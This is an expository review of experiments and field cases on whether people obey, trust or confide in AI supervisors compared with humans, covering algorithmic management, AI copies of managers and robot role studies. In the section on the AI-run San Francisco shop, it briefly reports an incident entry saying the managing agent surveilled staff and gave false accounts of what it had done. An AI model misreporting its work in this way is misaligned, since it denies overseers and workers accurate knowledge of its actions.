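The researchers also used an algorithm called a causal forest to test whether the gap varied between people. It repeatedly sorted participants from the first experiment into groups with similar traits and compared adherence to the human and the AI within each group. It predicted that 90 per cent of people would follow the AI less than the human. The predicted change in adherence from human to AI ranged from a drop of 0.27 to a rise of 0.04.

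The most important trait was a general tendency to follow leaders without dissent. People who scored high on it showed a larger gap in compliance between the two supervisors than people who scored low. The gap was also larger among people who were older, had worked longer, had spent more years under supervisors, or were optimistic about AI. These results do not show who complied most overall.

If people obeyed a supervisor purely because of the position, those who follow human leaders unconditionally should follow an AI leader in the same way. The larger gap between their obedience to human and AI supervisors suggests that they defer partly to the person. But the explanation may be simpler: people who rarely obey a human supervisor can't obey an AI much less, so a large gap can appear only among people who obey humans in the first place.

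### Good advice from an AI supervisor

Earp and colleagues point out that people often expect human subordinates to question or even override unethical orders, so participants who resisted the AI's instruction may have been doing what a good employee should. But if people followed the AI less only because of moral objections, they would follow an AI supervisor's good advice as readily as a human's.

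Xu, Zhao and Yu (2024), in *Ethical behavior recommendations proposed by AI supervisors*, found that they did not. In six experiments, people in China imagined being employees whose human or AI supervisor recommended a good deed. There were 1,642 participants, including 179 in pilot studies. As in the pay-cut experiments, the supervisor evaluated the participants' performance, and participants proposed a figure before and after hearing from the supervisor. The table shows four of the experiments.

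| What the supervisor recommended | Adherence to human | Adherence to AI | Effect size (*d*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Volunteering 416 hours a year for the environment | 0.67 | 0.34 | 0.30 |
| Walking 98,000 steps in a week to raise money for charity | 0.64 | 0.45 | 0.36 |
| Giving 5,600 yuan of a 10,000-yuan bonus to a team member in difficulty | 1.02 | 0.67 | 0.35 |
| Giving 5,600 yuan of such a bonus toward surgery for a colleague's child | 0.72 | 0.47 | 0.37 |

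These were recommendations rather than orders, and the message about walking said that people remained free to choose. Some were demanding, since 416 hours a year is eight hours every weekend. The result for environmental volunteering is the least secure, because it barely reached significance (*p* = 0.047) and was not significant after the researchers controlled for age, gender and familiarity with AI (*p* = 0.067).

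People followed the AI less than a human supervisor, and the gap was about as large for good advice as for unethical instructions. They seem to give an AI supervisor less weight whether it recommends generosity or discrimination, so their weaker obedience is not evidence of better morals. If a company replaced its managers with AI to prevent another scandal, fewer employees might go along with wrongdoing, but it might also be harder to persuade them to help a colleague. The pay-cut researchers considered replacing human supervisors for this purpose but were reluctant to recommend it because people still followed the AI to some extent.

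The similar effect sizes do not prove that morality makes no difference, because the two sets of experiments used different tasks and countries, and neither included good and bad instructions in the same experiment. Adherence is also an imperfect measure of good behaviour. A person who planned to give 8,000 yuan and reduced it to 5,600 on the supervisor's advice would get a perfect adherence score of 1.

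### Fear of being judged

Xu and colleagues thought people might follow an AI less because they worry less about its opinion of them. In their third experiment listed above, participants rated statements such as "If I perform poorly, Manager Liu will look down on me". For those with an AI supervisor, the statements used the algorithm's name instead. People worried only somewhat less about the AI's judgment than the human's, with average ratings of 3.8 and 4.3. This difference accounted for about a ninth of the gap in adherence (0.04 of 0.35). Perceived mind as a whole did not explain the gap, but one part of it, the ability to communicate, accounted for a similarly small share. In the experiment about the sick child, fear of judgment accounted for about 40 per cent of the gap.

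Those estimates are correlational, so Xu and colleagues also varied whether people had reason to fear the supervisor's judgment. They told 272 people to imagine that their company was raising money after an earthquake. Some read that the supervisor would evaluate everything they did, including this donation, and write a personal report. Others read that the supervisor would evaluate only their work, not the donation. When the donation was evaluated, adherence was 0.72 with the human supervisor and 0.50 with the AI. When it was not, adherence did not differ significantly between the two.

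Being evaluated also mattered more than who gave the advice. Adherence averaged 0.61 when donations were evaluated and 0.26 when they were not. Even participants with the AI supervisor complied much more when it would judge their donation than participants overall did when nobody would. An employer could therefore give an AI supervisor considerable influence just by connecting it to performance reviews, and employees who complied might be worried mainly about the people who read those reviews.

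Fear of judgment fits the robot experiments, where people swore at a robot and argued with it more freely than with a human. It fits the pay-cut experiments less well, because participants almost never wrote about fearing revenge, and the gap remained in the bonus experiment, where the supervisor had no control over anyone's career. But participants could have cared about the supervisor's opinion without expecting revenge, and the pay-cut researchers did not measure this.

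### A more human-like supervisor

Xu and colleagues found that people followed an AI more closely when it seemed more human. In their last experiment, an AI manager recommended volunteering at a children's home. One version introduced itself in the first person, beginning "Hi! I'm Archie", while the other was called "Algorithm CyBer" and described in the third person. Adherence was 0.42 for CyBer, 0.62 for Archie and 0.72 for a human manager, so the friendly name and first-person introduction closed about two-thirds of the gap between CyBer and the human.

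In the pay-cut study, giving the AI a human name, a human-like voice and emotions made no difference. The morality of the instruction may explain the contrast. The researchers note that people tend to blame an AI more for wrongdoing when it seems to have a more developed mind. This blame could cancel out any extra authority when the AI tells people to discriminate, but not when it asks them to help children. Having Archie and CyBer each give both kinds of instruction could test this.

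How human an AI seems also depends on the observer, as some people readily see human qualities in animals or machines. In the experiment about the sick child, Xu and colleagues found a statistically significant gap between human and AI supervisors only among people low in this tendency. But the estimated gap was 0.30 in that group and 0.19 in the other, and both estimates were uncertain enough that the real difference between the groups could be small.

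### Imagined supervisors and language models

Nine of these ten experiments asked people to imagine a job, a boss and the consequences of refusing. CompNet and CyBer existed only as names and descriptions. People with a real job to lose might follow an AI much more closely, and workers interviewed for *From Tool to Agent* (2026) found that departing from an AI manager's instructions left them worse off. Giving away an imaginary bonus is also easy, so the experiments on good advice may overstate how generous people would be under either kind of supervisor.

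The imaginary supervisors also gave their instruction once and did not respond to objections. A language model could explain the instruction, answer objections and repeat the order, as Milgram's experimenter did. The exchange might wear people down or give them a chance to talk the supervisor out of the instruction. Researchers have put real AI managers in charge of people's pay, as in *Experimental Evidence That AI-Managed Workers Tolerate Lower Pay Without Demotivation* (2025), but those managers evaluated performance and did not tell anyone to harm a third person.

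In a more recent experiment, a language model did choose the rule that people were told to follow, though it did not talk to them. In *AI Versus Humans as Authority Figures*, Suri, Gächter and Kube (2026) showed each of 977 people in the United States 20 ten-cent coins, which disappeared one per second. People could press "Stop" at any time and keep the remaining coins, but the rule was to wait until a minus sign changed to a plus. This took 12 seconds, so obeying cost them $1.20 out of a possible $2. There was no penalty for breaking the rule, and breaking it harmed nobody.

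When participants read that ChatGPT had chosen the rule, 64.3 per cent followed it, compared with 63.9 per cent when they read that another user of the recruitment website had chosen it. Suri and colleagues had expected people to follow the human's rule more often. The results fell within the 6.7 percentage points they had set as the limit for treating the two rates as equivalent. People felt less close to ChatGPT than to other users of the website, but this did not make them less likely to follow its rule.

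This result fits the idea that the gap depends on fear of judgment, though it seems to conflict with the gap in the other experiments. Nobody was going to evaluate participants for taking the coins early, just as nobody was going to evaluate the earthquake donations in the condition where Xu and colleagues found no significant gap. Another difference is that the human who chose the rule was a stranger with no authority over the participant, so ChatGPT only had to match the influence of an equal. To test whether it can match a boss's influence, researchers could let either ChatGPT or a human decide who is invited back for more paid work, then have that supervisor ask people to do something they think is wrong.

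## Workers managed by AI

The people who imagined working under CompNet or Algorithm CyBer could ignore an instruction without real consequences, but employees who take orders from software usually can't. Algorithmic management, in which software does some or all of a manager's work, is older than chatbots and includes programs that set shifts, assign tasks and rate performance. *AI and jobs* (del Rio-Chanona, Ernst and colleagues, 2025) reports that adoption among employers has reached 90 per cent in the United States and 79 per cent across European countries. Workers who follow the software's instructions may accept it as a superior, or they may just want to keep their jobs.

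### Doing what the system says

*From Tool to Agent* draws on interviews with 16 workers in the United States who had used an AI system at work for at least three months. Six were doctors, five worked in banks, and the rest were two crew members at a multinational chain, a recruiting director, a marketing manager and a supply chain analyst. Each interview took place at the person's workplace and lasted about an hour and a half, and the workers showed how they used the system. A second researcher independently coded part of the transcripts and agreed closely with the first.

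The researchers sorted the systems into three roles. For the doctors, AI was an assistant that suggested diagnoses or flagged anomalies, and one radiologist said, "We make the final call." In the banks, it was an arbiter that approved or refused loans, and staff had to explain its decisions. For the remaining five workers, it was a manager that assigned work or made recommendations everyone was expected to follow.

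These five described the system's output as presumed correct, so they had to explain themselves only when they departed from it. The recruiting director said that once the AI had made a recommendation, "choosing something else feels like the decision that needs defending". At the chain, a person came in to check whether the crew was following the automated schedule, and nagged them if they weren't. The consequences these workers described were mostly having to justify themselves and being nagged, which are milder than losing pay or a job.

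Some workers ignored the system anyway. One crew member said they would follow the schedule for a while after a check, but "eventually, we just go back to what we want". The supply chain analyst complained about colleagues who said they would do their own thing, because this "breaks everything for everyone else".

The finding that it was hard to deviate from the system's recommendations follows partly from how the researchers defined a manager. They classed a system that made recommendations as a manager only if the organisation expected people to follow them and to justify any departure. If the recruiting director had been free to disregard the recommendations, the same software would have counted as an assistant. The interviews therefore illustrate what it is like to work under such a system, but they can't show that people defer to an AI because it has a manager's role. The software's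 role also differed by occupation, and doctors might insist on making the final decision whatever role it had.

The bank interviews offer a little evidence about how customers see an AI that makes decisions. One banker said of customers whose loans the software had refused, "They're not asking the system why they were denied; they're asking me." The customers seem to have treated the banker as the person who owed them an answer, though they might also have had no way to question the software.

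### A copy of the boss

The crew member who went back to working as they wanted also missed talking to managers and colleagues, because the system had replaced many of those conversations. Some companies are now trying AI that imitates a particular manager and can hold such conversations. The AI learns from the manager's messages and past decisions, and may copy their voice and appearance.

*When Your Boss Is an AI Bot* (Hu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) reports on six two-hour workshops with 13 managers and 10 workers. Each participant wrote a short story about a future workplace with an AI copy of a manager, and the others responded as if they worked there.

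Workers were willing to let a copy of their manager approve leave, pass on information, answer quick questions and give feedback while the manager was travelling. Some liked that it would demand less of them than the manager would. One said that if a copy was presenting results, "I'll just leave it on in the background", as in a video meeting with the camera off. This worker would accept information from the copy but wouldn't give it the attention a boss normally gets.

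The workers objected to an AI copy of their manager taking over personal conversations. A junior programmer wanted one-to-one meetings with the real manager in order to make a good impression. Others thought that a manager who sent a copy was telling them their work was unimportant, and one asked why they should respect a manager who couldn't be bothered to work with them. These workers were blaming the human manager for failing to do what a manager owes an employee. One worker also wanted a human to review any decision about hiring, firing or promotion, since people's livelihoods depend on it.

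Participants sometimes disagreed about which tasks a copy should take over. A vice president thought it could run the introductory sessions for new employees, which he found repetitive, but a worker with less than two years' experience said that was when she would most want a real person.

A copy's authority depended first on the manager it imitated. Workers who trusted the manager expected to trust the copy more than a generic AI. But they also worried that they wouldn't know whether a message came from the manager or the software, or whether the manager would stand by it. One said she would probably be blamed if she revised her work on the copy's advice and it went wrong.

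Workers therefore wanted explicit agreements about where a manager could use a copy. One suggested that he and his manager could decide together which conversations to delegate. A manager proposed labelling each copy with its level of authorisation, so that people could ignore it until it reached "Gold" and would then have to carry out its commands. These proposals count against a simple version of the role hypothesis, in which a copy with the manager's name, face and manner would have the manager's authority from the start. The participants wanted to know which parts of that authority the manager had delegated.

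Agreement to the copies means less if people can't easily refuse, and both managers and workers expected companies to replace anyone who refused the copies. Participants suggested a protected right to "human-only" interactions and appeals organised by a union or another third party. They were discussing imagined workplaces, and the researchers had encouraged them to think beyond present technology. Most participants were also under 35 and worked in fields such as design, media and technology, so warehouse or restaurant staff might have different views on what is acceptable.

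### The same effort for an algorithm

Dong, Bonnefon and Rahwan (2024) surveyed 488 people in the United Kingdom for *Toward human-centered AI management*. They found that 66 per cent disapproved of replacing human managers with AI, about twice as many as disapproved of AI assistants or co-workers. They then ran an experiment to test whether an AI's role affects how people work as well as what they approve of.

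In one experiment, 504 workers hired on Amazon Mechanical Turk took a 100-item personality test. Some were told that a researcher would judge whether they had taken the test seriously, and others that an algorithm would. A $1.30 bonus depended on the verdict. Both managers applied the same criteria, such as whether someone had given nearly the same answer throughout. The next day, 363 of the workers returned for the result. Half of them received the wrong verdict, so some careful workers were told they would get no bonus.

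Of the workers managed by the algorithm, 63.9 per cent met the researchers' criteria for taking the test seriously, compared with 64.3 per cent of those managed by the human. The two groups also reported similar effort, enjoyment and autonomy. Careful workers who were refused the bonus felt unfairly treated, but the type of manager did not significantly affect how strongly they felt this. It also made no significant difference to whether people would do a similar job again.

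The difference in performance was tiny, but with groups of this size the true figure for the algorithm could be about 9 percentage points lower or 8 points higher. Dong and colleagues also calculated a Bayes factor, which compares how well two hypotheses predict the data. The data were about 26 times more likely if the manager made no difference than under the alternative they tested. This is better evidence than a non-significant result alone, but the figure depends on the alternative. When the observed difference is close to zero, a hypothesis that predicts a large effect will fit the data poorly.

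The experiment is a limited test of obedience, because neither manager gave an order that anyone might have wanted to refuse. Workers had accepted a 15-minute job and wanted the bonus. According to a study plan on AsPredicted, a website where scientists record their hypotheses in advance, replacing a human manager with an algorithm should make almost no difference if pay and working conditions mostly determine how people work. It should matter, however, if the relationship with the manager motivates them. Equal effort under both managers could therefore mean that people responded to the algorithm as they would to a human boss, or that they would have worked just as hard for the money with no boss at all.

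The survey and experimental results don't conflict, although Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues describe the contrast between them as a gap between attitudes and behaviour. A person can oppose AI managers and still fill in a questionnaire carefully for $1.30. The survey and the experiment also involved different people in different countries.

*Experimental Evidence That AI-Managed Workers Tolerate Lower Pay Without Demotivation* describes an experiment in a workplace built in the video game Minecraft, where 382 players had three ten-minute rounds to make an iron pickaxe. A manager's character watched them, then rated them as beginner, intermediate or advanced, which paid nothing, 20 cents or 50 cents. Human managers paid an average of 29 cents a round. An AI that followed rules devised by humans paid 18 cents, about 40 per cent less, but its workers did not report significantly less fairness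 or motivation.

"Tolerate" is a strong word for this, because each worker had only one type of manager, so nobody saw their pay fall or knew what a human would have paid. Human managers were also generous, giving the top rating 46 per cent of the time although only 31 per cent of workers had rated themselves as advanced. The AI rated people as intermediate 88 per cent of the time, and most workers had given themselves that rating.

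Workers did react differently to ratings from a human and from the rule-based AI. Those managed by a human felt much more fairly treated when the rating matched or exceeded their own view of their skill than when it fell short. This effect was weaker under the AI. The researchers suggest that people see less disrespect in a low rating from a machine. A second AI, trained on people's ratings of gameplay videos, paid only 11 cents a round, and its workers did feel less fairly treated and became less motivated. An AI can therefore act as a boss and control people's pay even if its opinion matters less to them than a human boss's would.

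### Lower status under an algorithm

Working for an AI can also change how people think others see them. *Algorithmic management diminishes status* (Jago, Raveendhran and colleagues, 2024) reports five studies, the last of which used a real AI manager. In the first, 229 full-time US workers imagined that an algorithm had replaced their boss, and they expected other people to respect them less. In the second, people anticipated more negative feelings about remote jobs managed mainly by an algorithm, partly because they expected lower status.

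The third and fourth studies examined the reason. People assumed that an algorithm could manage only simple work, so they inferred that anyone working under one, including themselves, must have a simple job.

For the fifth study, Jago and colleagues built a manager with GPT-3, an early large language model from OpenAI. It gave people instructions for a brainstorming task, commented on their work and offered them money as an incentive. The people it managed still inferred that they had lower status, even though they had experienced its management and the task was creative.

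This doesn't contradict the null result on Mechanical Turk, since people may work just as hard in a job they think commands less respect. It also isn't clear evidence that they accept an AI as their superior. Someone could regard the algorithm as a mere tool and still conclude that a job it can manage must be easy. If so, the loss of status may fade as people get used to AI that does complex work.

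People's willingness to work under an AI also depends on whether it rewards them. Han, Cui and Yasseri (2026), in *Visual Anthropomorphism Shifts Evaluations of Gendered AI Managers*, ran two experiments with 2,505 people, who solved a puzzle in groups and heard that an AI manager would give the best player a bonus of 50 pence, but the winner was chosen at random. In the first experiment, with 1,157 people, winning or losing explained 7.5 per cent of the variation in willingness to work with the AI that the other factors left unexplained. Whether the AI was described as competent or less competent explained only 0.7 per cent by the same measure, although the description mattered more to people who had lost.

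Calling the AI "she" or "he" made no significant difference. In the second experiment, which showed a face instead of a description, people rated feminine-looking managers as more competent and trustworthy, mainly when the news was good. Neither experiment included a human manager, so they can't show whether people judge a human boss by the same standard. But people who receive bonuses from an AI may see it as a good manager, whatever they think of its right to manage.

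### An AI that ran a shop

In April 2026, the startup Andon Labs opened a shop in San Francisco called Andon Market and put an AI agent named Luna in charge. KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco* reports that Luna received $100,000 and a three-year lease, with the goal of making a profit. Luna advertised jobs, interviewed applicants and hired staff. Axios' *We visited San Francisco's AI-run store so you don't have to* (2026) adds that Luna controlled stock and prices, while human attendants greeted customers and restocked shelves.

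Staff received their directions through Slack, according to Particle.news' *AI Bot Luna Runs a San Francisco Store in Live Retail Experiment*. Luna once failed to schedule a worker for a day. OECD's *AI Store Manager Lies, Surveils Workers, and Makes Erroneous Decisions* (2026), an entry in a database of AI incidents, adds that Luna monitored employees, gave false accounts of what it had done and tried to hire someone in Afghanistan because of system errors.

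In August, *Claude Was Put in Charge of Human Workers—and Fired One* (Perrigo, 2026) reported the first dismissal, in which Claude, the Anthropic model managing the shop, fired an employee. The employee had been late for 17 of 23 shifts, according to *What Happens When AI is in Charge?* (Employment Practices Solutions, 2026). Claude was slow to act because the staff handbook had dropped out of its working memory.

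People are late for human bosses too, and being late is different from refusing an order, so the lateness is weak evidence of contempt for an AI boss. The missing handbook may have mattered more, because breaking a rule that nobody enforces has few consequences. A human manager would probably have noticed the problem sooner.

Fortune (2026) reports that the shop's two full-time workers were legally employed by Andon Labs rather than Luna, and that the company guaranteed their pay and legal protections. Andon Labs could therefore overrule Luna, and the workers had less to fear from its mistakes than if their wages had depended on the AI. The dismissal also had force only because Andon Labs backed it. The company could have told the employee to ignore the message and come to work as usual.

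### The employer behind the software

The same is true of less experimental workplaces, and it makes compliance hard to interpret. Suppose a worker gains *g* by ignoring an instruction, that someone will notice with probability *p*, and that being caught costs the worker *c*. A worker who cares only about the consequences will ignore the instruction if

*g* > *p* × *c*.

For example, a café worker might value switching from her scheduled station to another at $3 a shift. If a reprimand would be as bad for her as losing $20 and a supervisor checks one shift in ten, disobedience has an expected cost of $2, so she chooses her own station. If the supervisor checks one shift in four, the expected cost rises to $5 and she follows the schedule. She would make the same choices whether a person or a program had written the schedule.

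The crew at the multinational chain behaved much like this, following the system after a check and then gradually returning to their own habits. Better monitoring would probably have made them more obedient without making them see the software as more of an authority. Software can often do this monitoring itself, so workers might obey an AI manager more than a human one only because it detects more of what they do.

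Human managers have an employer behind them too, and people also relax when a human boss leaves the room. Compliance at work is therefore weak evidence that workers respect any manager's authority, human or AI. If workers obey both kinds of manager only to avoid trouble, they are responding to the employer's power over them, even though they appear to be responding to the AI's role. The role matters to them only as a sign of which instructions the employer will enforce.

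Some workers have reasons to comply that involve neither punishment nor the AI's authority. The supply chain analyst objected to people ignoring the system because others depended on the plan. A worker who follows the plan to avoid letting colleagues down is cooperating with them, and might follow a plan written on a whiteboard for the same reason.

Researchers could learn more from how workers behave when nobody checks. A chain could randomly assign some branches to a human scheduler and others to software, then announce certain weeks in which no one would monitor whether staff followed the schedule or punish them if they didn't. If staff kept to the human's schedule in those weeks but abandoned the software's, the human would have some authority that the software lacked. If they kept to both equally, the researchers would still need to ask why, since staff might follow a schedule because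 it is convenient.

Comparing workers with different bargaining power is another way to tell the explanations apart. One worker in the workshops run by Hu and colleagues predicted that people would successfully refuse AI copies of their managers in industries where talent is scarce. If that is right, a programmer with three other job offers would disobey an AI manager, while a warehouse worker with none would obey it, even though the AI had the same role toward both.

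## The same machine in different roles

A worker's job prospects and a product's design can both affect how people treat an AI. To isolate the effect of the role, researchers have to keep the machine the same and change only its role. A few studies have done this, mostly with robots, and in one of them the robot had less influence when it was in charge.

### Two roles and two requests

Suppose people spend a week with a chatbot, all doing the same mix of conversation and small paid tasks. The chatbot has the same name, voice and abilities for everyone, but the researchers introduce it to half of them as a companion and to the other half as their supervisor. At the end of the last session, when everyone is free to leave with full pay, the chatbot tries to keep them for ten more minutes. It tells some people that it will be lonely when they go, and orders others to stay and redo work they know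 is correct. The percentages below are invented to show what the role hypothesis might predict.

| | Stay when it says it is lonely | Stay when it orders them to |
|---|---|---|
| Companion | 60% | 30% |
| Supervisor | 40% | 50% |

The companion does better with a need and the supervisor does better with an order. A single number combines the two differences:

(60 − 40) − (30 − 50) = 40 percentage points.

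If people just liked the companion more, they would stay with it more often whichever message it used, and the differences would cancel out. Other explanations would produce only half of the pattern. The word "companion" might make people believe that the chatbot can feel, which would make them more likely to stay with the lonely companion but give them no reason to obey the supervisor. Trust in the supervisor's expertise wouldn't give them a reason to obey either, because they know the work is already correct.

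Four more groups, with a human in each role, would show whether people treat the chatbot as they treat a person. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting an effect as large as the invented one, the experiment would need about 50 people per group. It would need nearly 200 per group to detect an effect half that size.

No published experiment seems to have varied both a machine's need for care and its authority to give orders in this way. Existing experiments either change a machine's role without giving it a need, or give it a need but no authority.

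Calling a machine a supervisor may not be enough to make people see it as one. In *The New Social Image* (2026), people saw an AI at work more as a superior when it took more initiative, and more as a subordinate when it was less competent. A companion and a supervisor that behave identically might therefore seem to have the same rank, so researchers should ask participants how they saw the machine.

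### A robot co-worker with three ranks

In *Whose Job Is It Anyway?*, Hinds, Roberts and Jones (2004) changed little besides the label they gave a work partner. They had 292 students work for about 20 minutes in a pretend parts depot with a partner called Chip. The student read out a list of parts and took them from the drawers, while Chip said which drawer to open and carried the bins. Written instructions described Chip as the student's subordinate, peer or supervisor.

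Chip came in three versions: a man, a robot with a face, hair and a baseball cap, and the same robot in an angular metal casing. The man who played the human Chip also controlled the robots and spoke for them from the next room. He always followed the same script and did not know which rank the student had read about. Chip's stated rank had some effect, since students rated their own leadership at 4.5 out of 7 when Chip was their subordinate and 3.6 when Chip was their supervisor.

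Hinds and colleagues planted five problems in the task, such as a drawer with too few parts of the right colour, and used video recordings to measure how much students relied on Chip to solve them. Afterwards, every pair received the same mix of good and poor scores, and students rated how much credit and blame their partner deserved.

| Partner | Reliance (out of 5) | Credit (out of 7) | Blame (out of 7) |
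|---|---|---|---|
| Human subordinate | 4.69 | 4.51 | 3.20 |
| Human peer | 4.81 | 4.76 | 3.12 |
| Human supervisor | 4.69 | 4.35 | 3.50 |
| Robot subordinate | 4.51 | 4.47 | 3.13 |
| Robot peer | 4.60 | 4.39 | 3.07 |
| Robot supervisor | 4.41 | 4.08 | 3.83 |

Hinds and colleagues expected students to rely most on a robot supervisor, but the robot's rank made no significant difference to how much they relied on it. Any difference had to be small, because nearly everyone consulted the robot nearly every time. Students also felt about equally responsible for the task whatever the robot's rank.

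Rank did affect how students judged the robot, as they gave a supervisor significantly less credit and significantly more blame than a peer or subordinate. Hinds and colleagues call this the "Dilbert effect", after the comic strip about office workers and their undeserving boss. They suggest that people react badly to a supervisor who lacks the skills or authority to match the title. The robot supervisor carried bins and knew where things were, while the student set the pace. Earp and colleagues similarly argue that a hierarchy works well only if each partner is suited to its position.

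The human supervisor also received the least credit and the most blame of the three human partners. Rank therefore changed judgments of the robot and the human in the same direction, as it should if people respond to the role. Being a supervisor seems to have worsened judgments of the robot more than judgments of the human, but each group had only about 32 students, so this difference could be due to chance, as could the extra blame for the human supervisor.

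The wording of the questionnaire may also have contributed to the effect. It replaced the word "partner" with the role, so students rated statements such as "My supervisor is to blame for most of the problems", and some may have been thinking of supervisors in general. The experiment shows how people judge a robot boss, but it did not test whether they obey one, because Chip never ordered anyone to do something they did not want to do.

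### A robot in charge of the session

Saunderson and Nejat (2021), in *Persuasive robots should avoid authority*, gave the robot a more substantial role. According to Popular Science's *Do we trust robots enough to put them in charge?*, they tested 32 people aged 18 to 41 with the humanoid robot Pepper. For half of the participants, Pepper was the experimenter. They knocked on a door, heard Pepper invite them in and found nobody else in the room. Saunderson watched through a camera as they looked around for a person. For the other half, Saunderson ran the session himself and introduced Pepper as a helper.

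The tasks tested attention and memory. In one, people listened to a string of directions such as up, down, left and right, then named the grid square where the directions led. They gave a first answer, Pepper suggested another, and they gave a final one. The suggestion was always correct, according to Cosmos' *Beware the robot bearing gifts*, so people did best by accepting it.

Saunderson and Nejat distinguished formal authority, which comes from a position such as boss or teacher, from real authority, which is control over things people want. To vary real authority, they had each participant do a set of three tasks twice. The robot, Pepper, offered money for correct answers in one set and imposed financial penalties for wrong answers in the other, according to University of Toronto Engineering's *Humanoid robots that behave with less authority are more persuasive*. Cosmos describes a friendly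 robot that gave rewards and an authoritative one that punished, but the researchers varied the robot's role separately from its use of rewards or penalties.

As a peer, Pepper was about 60 per cent persuasive with both men and women. As the experimenter, it persuaded only about 25 per cent of men and 45 per cent of women. It was also more persuasive when it offered rewards than when it threatened penalties.

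Saunderson and Nejat had expected the robot to be more persuasive as an authority, as human authorities usually are. They suggest that people may not have accepted it as a legitimate authority, or may have found it domineering or a threat to their autonomy. Saunderson told Popular Science that legitimacy depends on a sense of shared identity and on trust that the authority can achieve a common goal. Most participants had probably never met a social robot, and they might have seen one they knew well as more legitimate.

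The difference between men and women is especially uncertain. If the sexes were evenly divided, only about eight men worked under the robot experimenter.

A human's presence could also explain part of the main result. In a recording from Hopkin's *To Better Persuade a Human, a Robot Should Use This Trick*, the human experimenter hears a participant's guess and asks, "Ok, and Pepper, what do you think?" The question implies that the robot's opinion is worth hearing. When Pepper was in charge, no human was there to suggest this. A better comparison would put a human in the room in both versions or in neither.

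Persuasion is also different from obedience. Even when Pepper ran the session, it acted as an adviser on the puzzle, giving people its answer and letting them decide. As the experimenter, it also told people to sit down and work through the tasks, and every participant finished the study. They followed its directions about the procedure while doubting its answers. The result counts against the idea that a high rank makes a robot more convincing, but not against the idea that people follow a high-ranking robot's orders.

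### Granting a request from above or from beside

In the switch-off experiment by Őrsi and colleagues at the University of Debrecen, people who had supervised the robot as it crossed a board of tiles and people who had worked with it as equals did not differ significantly in how often they left it on. The researchers had expected equals to grant its request to stay on more often.

They reasoned that people have more influence over those who depend on them. The board had seven rows of three tiles. In the equal version, the participant and the robot each had to follow a path that only the other knew, so each had to ask permission before moving and lost a turn if the other said no. In the other version, the robot still needed the participant's permission, but the participant had no path to follow and needed nothing from the robot.

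Each group had fewer than 40 people, so the experiment cannot rule out a fairly large effect of role. The data are consistent with equals being anywhere from about 16 percentage points less likely to about 27 points more likely than supervisors to leave the robot on.

The positions may also have stopped mattering by the time the robot spoke, because it asked to stay on after it had crossed the board, when there was nothing left to supervise. Őrsi and colleagues suggest building the request into the work itself. For example, the robot could say halfway across that it was frightened and wanted to stop, and the supervisor would then have to decide, in that role, whether to let it stop.

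Őrsi and colleagues did not give any participant a robot superior because they thought that present robots could not have power over people in situations where people have a real choice. Pepper did have such power in Toronto, though only over a set of puzzles, and it did not ask anyone for comfort. The two experiments together cannot supply the missing comparison, because one measured whether people switched off a Nao and the other measured whether they changed their answers for Pepper.

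An appeal to feelings can be persuasive even when the robot has no particular rank. University of Toronto Engineering reports that in an earlier study by Saunderson, emotional and logical appeals were the two most effective ways for a robot to influence people's decisions. Popular Science gives "I'll be sad if you don't help me with this" as an example of an emotional appeal, and says people responded to such appeals even though they knew the robot did not have those feelings. If a sad remark works for a robot with no particular rank, it might also work for a supervisor. People's willingness to comfort a lonely companion would then be weak evidence for the role hypothesis, unless they were less willing to comfort a lonely supervisor.

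### One chatbot as a friend, servant or stranger

Recent experiments with chatbots have tested trust and self-disclosure more often than compassion or obedience. In *Building and Repairing Trust in Chatbots* (2026), 132 students in Shanghai took investment advice from a chatbot called Tobi, whose messages were written by a hidden assistant. In each of seven rounds, the students had 100 virtual coins and decided how many Tobi could invest in digital art. As a friend, Tobi said "I", called the student "friend" and wrote casually. As a servant, it referred to itself as Tobi, called the student "master" and used formal, humble language.

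Students entrusted an average of 76 coins to the friend and 66 to the servant in the first round, and 82 and 69 in the second. Yet they rated the two as equally trustworthy in both rounds. The researchers arranged for the investments to lose money in the fourth and sixth rounds. After the first loss, trust ratings fell by 1.5 points out of 10 for the friend and 2.6 for the servant.

Ratings fell less for the AI friend, but there was no significant difference in how far students cut their investments after the first loss, or in how far ratings or investments recovered. The results only partly support the researchers' conclusion that friendship with an AI softens the effect of a failure and helps trust recover.

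The chatbot's way of speaking also changed with its role. A chatbot that says "I" seems more human than one that refers to itself by name, and some students may have disliked being called "master", so the friend's advantage could be due to how it spoke. Even if it was due to the role, trusting a friend with money is different from comforting one.

In *The Impact of a Chatbot's Ephemerality-Framing on Self-Disclosure Perceptions*, Cox, Jacobsen and van Berkel (2025) tested whether people open up more to a companion. They had 127 people in the United States chat with a bot on two days, once about loneliness and relationships and once about hobbies and tastes. The bot asked everyone the same questions on each topic, but introduced itself either as a "friendly companion" that would remember the conversation or as a "friendly stranger" that would not.

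The companion did worse when it started with personal questions. People who discussed loneliness on the first day rated their comfort at 5.2 out of 7 with the companion and 6.0 with the stranger. Among people who discussed hobbies first, the difference in comfort disappeared. They enjoyed the conversation about loneliness more with the companion (5.7) than with the stranger (4.8), and were keener to keep talking to the companion. One person said that starting with "safe/easy" topics such as books and music had made it easier to open up.

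People behave similarly with each other. They may confide in a stranger on a train because they will never meet again, and in a friend because they have built up trust. You would probably also be uneasy if someone announced that they were your companion and immediately asked about your broken relationships. The result suggests that calling a chatbot a companion does not immediately lead people to confide in it as they would in a companion, so experiments that last a few minutes may underestimate the effect of the role.

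However, Cox and colleagues changed the bot's memory along with its role. The companion told people it would remember what they said and displayed the first conversation during the second, so people may have been uneasy about privacy. The statistically significant differences were modest and came from many comparisons. There was no overall difference between companion and stranger in comfort, honesty or answer length.

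Cox and colleagues cite another experiment, by Zhang and others, in which people were more willing to confide in an agent that acted as a mentor than in one that acted as a servant. A mentor usually has higher standing than the person it advises, so people do not always respond badly to a machine above them. They may accept a machine's higher standing more easily when its role is to help them.

Researchers can keep a chatbot the same and change only how they introduce it. PsyPost's *Study finds users disclose more to AI chatbots introduced as human* describes an experiment in which 22 adults talked to two chatbots that used the same language. The participants disclosed more to the one they believed was human. The experiment was small and compared a human with a machine rather than two roles, but researchers could use the same method to introduce identical chatbots as a friend and a boss.

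### Human-likeness compared with role

Hinds and colleagues varied both Chip's rank and the robot's appearance, so their experiment allows a direct comparison of the two. Students felt less responsible for the task with the human-like robot than with the machine-like one (4.6 versus 5.0 out of 7) and gave it more credit (4.5 versus 4.1). Appearance did not significantly affect blame, the measure that rank affected most. Neither appearance nor rank significantly affected how much students relied on the robot. The human-like robot did not look very human, though. On average, 94 passers-by rated its human-likeness 3.7 out of 7, compared with 2.9 for the machine-like robot.

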